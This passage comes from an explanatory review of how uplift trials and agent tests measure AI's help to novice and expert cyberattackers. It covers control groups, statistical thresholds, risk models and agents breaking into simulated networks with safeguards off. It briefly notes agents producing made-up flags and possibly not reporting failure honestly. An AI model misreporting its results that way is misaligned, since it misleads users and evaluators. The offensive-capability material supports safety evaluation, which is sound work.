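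Under the original coding, a person passed the choice step if they requested the right materials. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested something and 56 of them passed. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so a lack of hands-on skill seemed to be stopping most people.

But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. The reanalysis used participants' notebooks to find out what they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong materials, including the four who had failed under the original coding. Another four had used the right materials with a method that couldn't work. That left 29 who could have succeeded at the hands-on step.

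| People with AI | Original coding | Recoded |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Could have succeeded at the hands-on step | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the hands-on step | 21% | 41% |

Recoding the same performances shifted the apparent bottleneck from the hands-on step to the choice of materials and method. Under the original coding, the choice step stopped 4 of 60 people and the hands-on step stopped 44. After recoding, the choice step stopped 31 and the hands-on step stopped 17.

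The benefit to expect from a better model depends heavily on the success rate at the hands-on step. If AI had given all 60 people the right materials and method, a 21 per cent success rate at that step would mean about 13 successes, hardly more than the actual 12, while a 41 per cent rate would mean about 25.

The higher figure is probably too optimistic. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues say only that the success rate "could be as high as" 41 per cent, because people who chose wrongly might have failed the hands-on step anyway. The 29 who chose correctly are also a selected group and may have been more capable than the rest. With only 29 people, the estimate is also imprecise, with a range of about 26 to 59 per cent.

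Using each person's last attempt could itself misclassify some failures. Someone might have chosen the right materials at first, failed at the hands-on work, and then switched to the wrong ones. The recoding would attribute the failure to their choice, even though it began with their hands-on skill. The reanalysis also covers only people with AI, so it helps explain why they failed but can't show whether AI made the choice step easier or harder than it was with the web alone.

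A computer-based exercise can have the same coding problem. If somebody opened every file, a record that they opened the right one is weak evidence that they recognised it.

### Explanations and logs

Asking people to explain a solution can reveal gaps in understanding that a correct answer hides. A total score, such as the 0-to-8 score in Basque and colleagues' reverse-engineering experiment, doesn't show where those gaps are, because two people can earn the same score for understanding different parts. Separate results for each checkpoint would be more useful, though participants could still copy an explanation from AI.

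Logs can help distinguish copying from understanding because they show what the AI told a person and what the person did next. Hong and colleagues collected chat logs, search histories, records of computer use and laboratory notebooks. The reanalysis depended on having more than one of these sources, since it used the record of requests to see what people asked for and the notebooks to see what they used.

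Simple counts of AI use are less informative. People with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but those who used it more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at the core task that participants completed most often. Heavy use may just be a sign of difficulty, so someone has to read the conversations. METR asks how researchers can search hundreds of pages for places where AI gave wrong advice.

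Participants' beliefs about whether AI helps may be interesting in themselves, but they don't show which bottleneck it removed. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

Hacking exercises leave more detailed traces than laboratory work because nearly everything happens on a computer. In the GAMBiT experiments, Beltz and colleagues collected system logs, network traffic, scored events and questionnaires. But logs don't show why people acted as they did. Someone who enters the same command five times may be carefully testing a hypothesis or may have run out of ideas.

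Researchers also need to know what state the practice system was in when an attempt began. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use progress that another model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money. If researchers recorded only how far the later model got, they would credit it with steps it hadn't done.

### Choosing the steps that matter

Researchers can't measure every step of every possible attack, so they need a way to choose which steps to measure. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) describes an approach Google DeepMind developed for testing models, which starts from whole attacks and works down to the difficult parts.

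The DeepMind team drew on expert advice, incident reports and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. It chose kinds of attack that were common, could do serious harm and seemed likely to benefit from AI. The paper mentions seven kinds but lists only six. The team then looked for bottlenecks in each, judging every stage by the time, effort and knowledge it normally requires and by how hard it is to repeat against many targets.

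For each bottleneck, the framework calls for tests of how much AI reduces these costs. The tests could measure how long a model, or a person using it, takes to complete the stage, how often they succeed, and how much expertise the prompts require. Evaluators can then combine the results into a single score for the model, perhaps giving more weight to common attacks or critical bottlenecks.

Measuring the time and effort each stage takes can reveal gains that recording only success or failure would miss. If AI cuts an expert's work on one stage from a month to a week, the completion rate may not change, but the expert can attack more often. The combined score is harder to interpret because an average can rise a lot from savings at stages that weren't stopping anyone, while an attack succeeds only if it passes every necessary stage.

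The framework's records of attempted AI use show where attackers thought AI might help, which isn't necessarily where they were stuck. Selecting attacks that seem likely to benefit from AI could also make evaluators miss unexpected benefits elsewhere.

The DeepMind team built 50 challenges and tried them on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early-2025 model now well out of date. It solved 12. Its success rate was 40 per cent on challenges about avoiding detection, but about 6 per cent on those about exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues suggest that the challenges about avoiding detection were easier for the model partly because they didn't usually require a long series of perfectly written commands. These results show where the model could do the work itself, but the study had no human participants, so it didn't test where the model would have helped a novice.

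### Bottlenecks in quantitative risk models

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, go further and estimate how much harm AI could add. They model nine scenarios, from simple fraud to state espionage. In simplified form, for each scenario:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

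To estimate an attack's chance of success, they divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 objectives, called tactics. They leave out a tactic if there is no clear way that failing at it would ruin the whole attack. An attacker must succeed at every remaining tactic.

Some tactics include several techniques, and the researchers model these separately only when the extra detail is useful. For example, they don't divide a tactic that attackers nearly always complete, because it isn't a likely bottleneck. They also don't divide one if nobody knows how the attackers would proceed.

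How the techniques combine determines whether a difficult one is a bottleneck. As an invented example, suppose a tactic has three independent techniques, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, and AI raises one of them to 60 per cent:

| What the attacker needs | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three techniques | 3% | 5% |
| Any one, with a chance to try all three | 66% | 80% |
| Any one, with a chance to try only one | 30% | 60% if they choose the improved technique, otherwise 30% |

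A trial that tested only one technique could find a large uplift that hardly matters in practice, because attackers had other ways to proceed.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their rules simplify real attacks. The models treat each tactic as either succeeding or failing, with no partial success, and leave out tactics that improve an attacker's chances but aren't essential. When an attacker has to use a tactic several times, experts estimate one overall probability, though someone who has managed it once may find it easier the next time.

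The researchers sometimes give preparatory tactics a 100 per cent chance of success, because an attack can't begin without them, and account for failures by lowering the number of attempts. If AI mainly helps novices get started, as the early gains in Aguirre and colleagues' trial may indicate, such a model would show more attempts rather than a higher chance of success.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effects in one scenario from its benchmark performance, and language models simulating experts produced estimates for all the scenarios. By these estimates, AI helps most with three tactics: getting into a system, running malicious code and causing the final damage. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. No trial measured AI's effect on the individual steps, so the results show only where human and simulated experts expect AI to help.

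The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about the chance of success at a step. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But if AI's main effect is to bring in more attackers, the most important part of the estimate is also among the least certain. An ordinary uplift trial can do little to reduce that uncertainty, because everyone in the trial has already agreed to attempt the task.

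## What should novices with AI be compared with?

AI's effect on novices can look large or small depending on what researchers compare them with. As an invented example, suppose that four kinds of attacker attempt the same challenge:

| Who attempts the challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Novices without AI | 10% |
| Novices with AI | 40% |
| Experts without AI | 70% |
| An AI agent working alone | 90% |

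Novices with AI score 30 points higher than novices without it. This difference is the uplift, the effect of having access to AI. Novices with AI still score 30 points lower than experts, so AI hasn't fully replaced expertise. They also score 50 points lower than the agent by itself, which suggests that they leave much of the AI's capability unused.

### Novices without AI

A control group "without AI" is becoming hard to define, because search engines now often show AI-written answers above the results. If researchers leave these answers on, they measure the advantage of one AI over another. Blocking the answers gives the control group a search tool that few people outside the trial still use.

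Paskov and colleagues heard about this problem when they interviewed their 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. Some studies gave the control group only basic search or software without AI, while others gave it access to human experts. The practitioners suggested agreeing on standard sets of control tools for common settings, and always stating which existing technology the AI is supposed to improve on. Standard sets would make trials easier to compare, though they would need frequent updating.

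The right control group also depends on the decision the study will inform. A developer deciding whether to release a model may want to know what it adds to the models people already have. A government that wants to know how much AI has changed the threat needs a control group without AI.

Relying only on the developer's comparison could hide a large change. Suppose 10 per cent of novices succeed without AI, and 20, 30 and 40 per cent succeed with three successive models. Each model raises the success rate by only 10 percentage points, so every release might seem acceptable, but together they quadruple it. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, warns of a similar "ratcheting" effect when developers judge a model only against other models.

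### Keeping the comparison fair

People in a control group can cheat by using AI on their own. This is much easier than cheating in a drug trial, where the control group usually has no way to get the drug. In the example above, if a third of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the group given AI, the control group's success rate rises from 10 to 20 per cent and the apparent uplift falls from 30 points to 20.

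The practitioners suggested monitoring the control group, blocking AI sites, lending participants restricted computers, and offering an "amnesty" to people who admit to cheating. Researchers could then exclude those who confess. But people who cheat may be unusually determined and might have done better than average anyway. In that case, excluding them would weaken the control group and exaggerate the uplift.

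*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends analyzing everyone in their assigned group for the main result and, as a check, also estimating the effect of actually using AI. In the example, everyone in the AI group used AI and a third of the control group did, a difference of two-thirds. Dividing the apparent uplift of 20 points by two-thirds gives the true uplift of 30. This correction works only if researchers know how many people in the control group used AI, and if group assignment affects success only by changing whether people use AI.

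Bonuses for success make participants' motivation more like an attacker's, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat by using AI. The control group can also benefit from AI without cheating if participants in the AI group share what they have learned. Researchers can reduce this by recruiting people who don't know each other or by scheduling the groups at different times.

The AI may change during a trial. A practitioner on a cybersecurity study noticed that a model which had readily run code began to refuse more often after an update. If the model changes for everybody at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures a changing product. If some participants have the old version and others the new one, their results don't measure the same thing.

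Such changes can be large. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated attack that no model, including the version AISI had tested earlier, had completed before. The practitioners want developers to guarantee researchers a fixed version, with an identifying label, for the length of a study. Researchers can't arrange this without the developers' help, and the public may be using something else by the time they publish.

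Participants also know whether they have AI, and this can affect how hard they try. Someone with AI may persist because they expect it to work, while someone without it may feel disadvantaged and give up. Researchers can't easily hide a chatbot from its user, but they can grade the work without telling graders which group produced it. The guidelines also recommend giving both groups the same interface apart from the AI, and recording effort, such as active time and the number of revisions.

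If a trial is meant to measure how much AI helps real attackers, any confidence that participants gain from knowing they have AI is part of the effect, because real attackers know it too. But the control group may be disappointed at not getting AI, and a novice outside a trial hasn't just been refused a tool that others received. If that disappointment makes people give up, the trial overstates uplift.

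### Untested tasks and old results

A trial can include only a few ways to attack a system, so AI that doesn't help with those may still help with others. A practitioner running a cybersecurity study worried that nobody would have reason to care about the uplift the study found if its practice systems weren't realistic.

The practitioners proposed shared task libraries to which several organisations would contribute. They also suggested asking domain experts and decision-makers before a trial how well its tasks represent the real activity, and what they would conclude from each possible result. Asking in advance would make it harder to dismiss the tasks only after an unwelcome result, though it wouldn't make them realistic. One risk of a shared library is that widely circulated tasks may end up in a model's training data.

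Results also go out of date quickly. RAND published its human trial eight months after starting it. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could complete by themselves, measured by the time human experts would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would have more than tripled in those eight months. Two later models did better than the trend predicted.

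People also become more used to AI over time. One practitioner complained that studies often confuse how well people use AI now with how well they might use a newly released model after a few years of practice. A trial normally measures only the first, but a decision to release a model depends on both.

To get results sooner, the practitioners suggested testing a study's design on AI agents before recruiting people, and learning from companies' staged product releases. If a company releases a tool in some regions first for reasons unrelated to its users, the other regions can serve as a control group until they get it. This method seems better suited to studying customer service than offensive cyber tasks, because few people will report whether they have attempted an attack, and successful attackers may be in a different region from their victims.

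The interviews predate today's most capable agents, and the sample was small. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 people, and only one of the 16 who agreed worked for an AI company. The researchers considered only one of the problems the practitioners described, the changing model, entirely specific to language models. Other fields have dealt with versions of the rest, though their usual remedies may not work as well here.

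### How strict should the evidence be?

The guidelines turn many of these concerns into 33 recommendations based on five principles. A trial should measure the ability it is meant to measure (construct validity), show that AI caused the difference (internal validity), make clear which people and settings the result applies to (external validity), have strong enough numerical evidence (statistical conclusion validity), and let others check the work. Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another, so good randomisation doesn't make a result useful if the outcome measured is meaningless.

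The guidelines' most demanding recommendation is to require a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, rather than the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if AI had no effect. The recommended threshold is stricter because false findings in a young field can set bad precedents. The guidelines allow a less strict threshold for direct replications and for trials registered in advance with more than 1,000 people per group.

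Most uplift trials are much too small for this threshold. When researchers have no better estimate, the guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. Standard calculations give the following figures:

| | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| People needed per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations | About 100 | About 170 |
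| The same, for an effect of 0.3 | About 175 | About 300 |
| Chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 with 55 people per group | About 55% | About 23% |
| Chance of detecting a rise in completion from 20% to 40% with 78 people per group | About 79% | About 47% |

Fifty-five people per group matches the median sample of 110 in the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed, and each group in RAND's trial had about 78. By the guidelines' estimate, testing whether AI helps novices more than skilled people takes about four times as many participants, which would mean more than 1,300 for an effect of 0.4.

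The stricter threshold does prevent false findings. Suppose researchers test 100 claims with 78 people per group, and 20 of the claims are true, each with a rise from 20 to 40 per cent. With the usual threshold, they would find about 16 of the true effects and report about four false ones. With the stricter threshold, they would almost never report a false one but would find only about nine of the true effects.

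A strict threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. That tradeoff may be good for a company claiming that its product makes workers more productive, but it is worse when the effect is a danger, because someone may treat the 11 missed effects as evidence of safety.

Suppose a trial with 78 people per group finds that AI raises completion from about 20 to about 35 per cent. The p-value is about 0.04, which misses the stricter threshold. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points, so the result is compatible with almost no uplift or with a large one. A developer who reported only "no significant uplift" would hide most of what the trial found.

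The guidelines instead recommend that researchers treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence, describe its strength in words such as "suggestive" or "strong", and report the size of the effect with a confidence interval. They suggest using an equivalence test to show that an effect is absent or small. This test checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Under this approach, the strict threshold limits how confidently researchers can announce an effect without requiring them to dismiss weaker evidence.

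Several results from earlier trials would count only as suggestive, including the faster understanding of programs among novice reverse engineers with AI (p = 0.03) and the faster progress of laboratory novices on one task (p = 0.02). Experienced penetration testers with an agent beat their partners in 18 of 20 pairs, a result that would easily meet the standard. A small trial can therefore meet it if the effect is large and the outcome measure is sensitive enough.

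Nobody has shown that following the guidelines improves research, and their developers acknowledge that some teams may find the full set hard to meet. The developers advise against using the guidelines to design studies or inform policy until experts have reviewed them and researchers have tried them out.

### Saying in advance what would change the conclusion

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts before writing STREAM, a standard for benchmarks in chemistry and biology. It addresses how clearly developers report a test, not how good the test is. Its main criteria don't cover uplift trials, though an appendix gives preliminary guidance on them. But much of its advice applies equally well to trials.

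STREAM asks developers to say what result would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance. In one of its example answers, an uplift of at least 30 percentage points among novices is one of five possible signs of elevated concern. The number is only an illustration, but setting a threshold beforehand prevents a developer from deciding afterwards that an uplift of that size is too small to matter. It also lets readers check whether the trial was large enough to distinguish such an uplift from zero.

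STREAM also recommends that developers predict how performance might change over the next three to six months, because users often find better ways to use a model after its release. In a novice trial, such a prediction would partly address the practitioners' worry that results describe only the present.

Some details of a dangerous test aren't safe to publish. STREAM suggests giving them to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and publishing that body's statement about them. The practitioners proposed something similar, with different levels of access for different readers. Three of the 16 studies they discussed were unlikely to be published, for security or commercial reasons, so even limited access would be an improvement.

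### Experts without AI

A comparison with experts shows how close AI brings novices to the people whose skill they lack. In the example at the start, AI closes half of the gap between novices and experts:

share of the gap closed = (40 − 10) / (70 − 10) = 50%

Comparing novices who have AI with experts answers the question in many safety frameworks more directly than measuring uplift alone. A 30-point gain in novices' success rate means something different if experts succeed 45 per cent of the time than if they always succeed.

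If the experts perform below their ability, a model looks more dangerous than it is. For example, if they are tired, badly paid or short of time, and only half of them succeed, novices with AI seem to have closed three-quarters of the gap. STREAM therefore asks developers to report how they recruited the people in a human comparison group, what tools and how much time these people had, how much of the time they used, and what motivated them to do well.

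Researchers also can't randomly assign people to be experts. Experts may differ from novices in age, education or interest in the task, so the gap between the groups can't be attributed to expertise alone. This matters more when the aim is to explain why novices with AI differ from today's experts than when it is only to describe how they compare.

Experts can use AI too, but according to the guidelines, many safety thresholds don't specify whether the people in the comparison have it. Suppose AI raises the experts' success rate from 70 to 95 per cent. Novices with AI have still closed half of the gap to unaided experts, but when both groups have AI, the gap narrows only from 60 points to 55. Unaided experts are the right comparison for testing whether AI replaces expertise, while experts with AI are the better one for testing whether expertise still gives an attacker or defender an advantage.

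AISI measures the difficulty of the tasks it gives to AI working alone by how long they take experts. Its testers timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in one collection and estimated the times for the rest. They then reported, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a fixed limit on how much text the model could process.

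This scale is most uncertain for the longest tasks, where it matters most. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few experts have attempted them. By May 2026, two models were completing nearly all of these tasks, so the collection could no longer measure the limits of their ability. Expert times are also an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI, which struggles with some tasks that people do quickly.

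### AI working alone

Comparing novices who use an agent with the same agent working alone shows what the person adds or loses. If the novices do as well as the agent alone, tests of the agent are enough to predict what novices can achieve with it. If they do worse, something is going wrong in how the person and the agent work together.

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues provided half of this comparison by retesting the challenges from RAND's human trial. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved all of them, including the harder ones that almost nobody in the trial had completed. Each challenge took under an hour, and the total cost was less than $20.

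The retest used newer models than the trial, let them run tools themselves, and involved no participant, so it can't show how much each change contributed. A researcher did have to step in when a process froze, and presumably knew what normal progress looked like. The help required no knowledge of security, but a novice might have waited for hours or given up.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* tested 12 combinations of model and agent software on fresh challenges from a live competition. The best would have come second among the top ten human teams, at a cost of about $96. However, people and agents didn't always struggle with the same challenges. Agents had trouble with some that required a lot of interaction with a system, which people found manageable. The researchers suggested letting agents do most of the work while people occasionally redirect them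 and check the results.

That study dates from February 2026, and agents have improved a lot since then. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The network had stronger protections than AISI's earlier ones, and its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in.

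*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74 per cent. The five hours in the headline aren't typical. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

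AISI listed several limits to the result. It had disabled the models' safeguards, so members of the public wouldn't have the same help. The network had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. The network was also small, had no real users, and didn't use the cloud services that most organisations rely on. One security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent updates. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

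Some of these limits could make the test easier than a real attack, but AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better agent software or a human guiding the model could improve the models' results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The test is therefore strong evidence of what the models can do alone, but only indirect evidence of what a novice could do with them.

Agents still fail at some tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports tests of the model on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. It did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels evidently don't match what is difficult for AI. A person might add something where the agent fails, but that person seems more likely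 to be an expert than a novice.

### Do novice trials still have a purpose?

There is now little reason to run another human trial on the challenges in RAND's trial just to see whether AI can help novices finish them, because an agent can do the work. Testing an agent costs a few dollars and takes hours, while a human trial takes months. RAND's retest used models available in April 2026, so the human results were already out of date when they appeared in May.

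Benchmarks also go out of date quickly. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected its hardest network to last "for a lot longer". But AISI can test the next model on a new network without recruiting anyone. If agents keep improving at this rate, the results of an eight-month trial may always be about a model that people have stopped using.

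However, an agent's success rate is not the same as that of a novice using it. Someone has to install the agent, give it a goal, decide whether to leave it running or restart it, and recognise whether it has succeeded. In these tests, specialists did all of this or designed the test so that it wasn't necessary. For instance, AISI gave its models one precise objective, while a novice would have to choose one.

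Suppose 70 per cent of novices manage to set up an agent and give it a workable goal, the agent then succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and 80 per cent of people recognise the result and see the task through. About 53 per cent of novices succeed:

0.70 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.53

With these invented figures, a perfect agent would raise the novices' success rate only to 56 per cent, while an easier setup that got 90 per cent of people started would raise it to 68 per cent. Tests of the agent alone would miss the larger gain from easier setup. Once agents are nearly perfect at a task, most of the remaining variation comes from people.

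Some evidence suggests that people go wrong in these ways. Some participants in CyLab Academy's competition submitted made-up flags without checking where their agents had found them. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* identifies trust in AI and dependence on it as new problems for novices. In RAND's human trial, half of the people with AI had a request refused by a model at least once. A test with safeguards disabled can't show whether a novice would rephrase the request, switch to another model or give up.

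The user's patience may matter too. A median run of 15 hours on AISI's network is short for a determined criminal, but a curious teenager might stop after two hours with no visible progress. Testing the agent alone can't show how long people will wait, what they will ask for next or when they will drop a failing approach.

Some of this may be temporary. Sperisen and colleagues expect installation to become easier, partly because chatbots can explain it. Better agents may also ask for a clearer goal, or report honestly when they have failed. If so, the person's contribution will keep shrinking, and a careful study of how novices handle today's agents may become outdated as quickly as the studies of chatbots did.

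The better-supported view is that novice trials are no longer a good way to find out whether AI can do a task that agents already complete alone. They are still the only direct way to find out how often ordinary people would complete such a task with the products available to them, and what stops the others. Neither RAND's retest nor AISI's network test put a novice in charge of an agent, so novices might succeed nearly always or much less often.

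A trial with that purpose would depend less on its control group. If almost no novice can do a task without AI, as on RAND's harder challenges, the uplift is nearly the same as the success rate with AI. A control group would mainly confirm what researchers already knew, though it would still be necessary for easier tasks, where some people succeed without AI.

### Adding defenders

Sperisen and colleagues argue that the bigger gap is in the tests themselves. Capture-the-flag challenges and undefended networks are becoming too easy for AI, so evaluations should include active defenders who can detect an attack and respond. AI may also be helping defenders, and a test of attack alone doesn't measure that.

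AISI had recognised the same weakness in its earlier networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that those networks had no active defenders and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. The December network added automatic protection but still had nobody to respond.

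A response matters because it makes mistakes costly. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *s*, and each failed attempt has a probability *d* of alerting a defender, who ends the attack. An attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability:

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *d*)

Without a defender, *d* is zero, and anyone who can keep trying will eventually succeed. If defenders catch 30 per cent of failed attempts, an attacker with a 20 per cent chance of success per attempt eventually succeeds about 45 per cent of the time, while one with a 50 per cent chance succeeds about 77 per cent of the time. In a test with no defender and unlimited time, both attackers would have the same success rate.

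Defenders would therefore make careful error recovery important again. An agent that tries everything, or a novice who tells it to keep going, could do well on an undefended network and badly on a defended one. The ability of the person or the agent to recognize when to abandon an approach, which is one difference between expert and novice debuggers, might also matter more.

Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. If one group of attackers faced better defenders than another, the difference could look like an effect of AI. Defenders would also learn from each attack, so later participants would face a harder test than earlier ones unless researchers varied the order or used new defenders. Researchers would also need to describe the defenders' AI as carefully as the attackers', because an attacker's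 uplift could fall to nothing if both sides gained equally.
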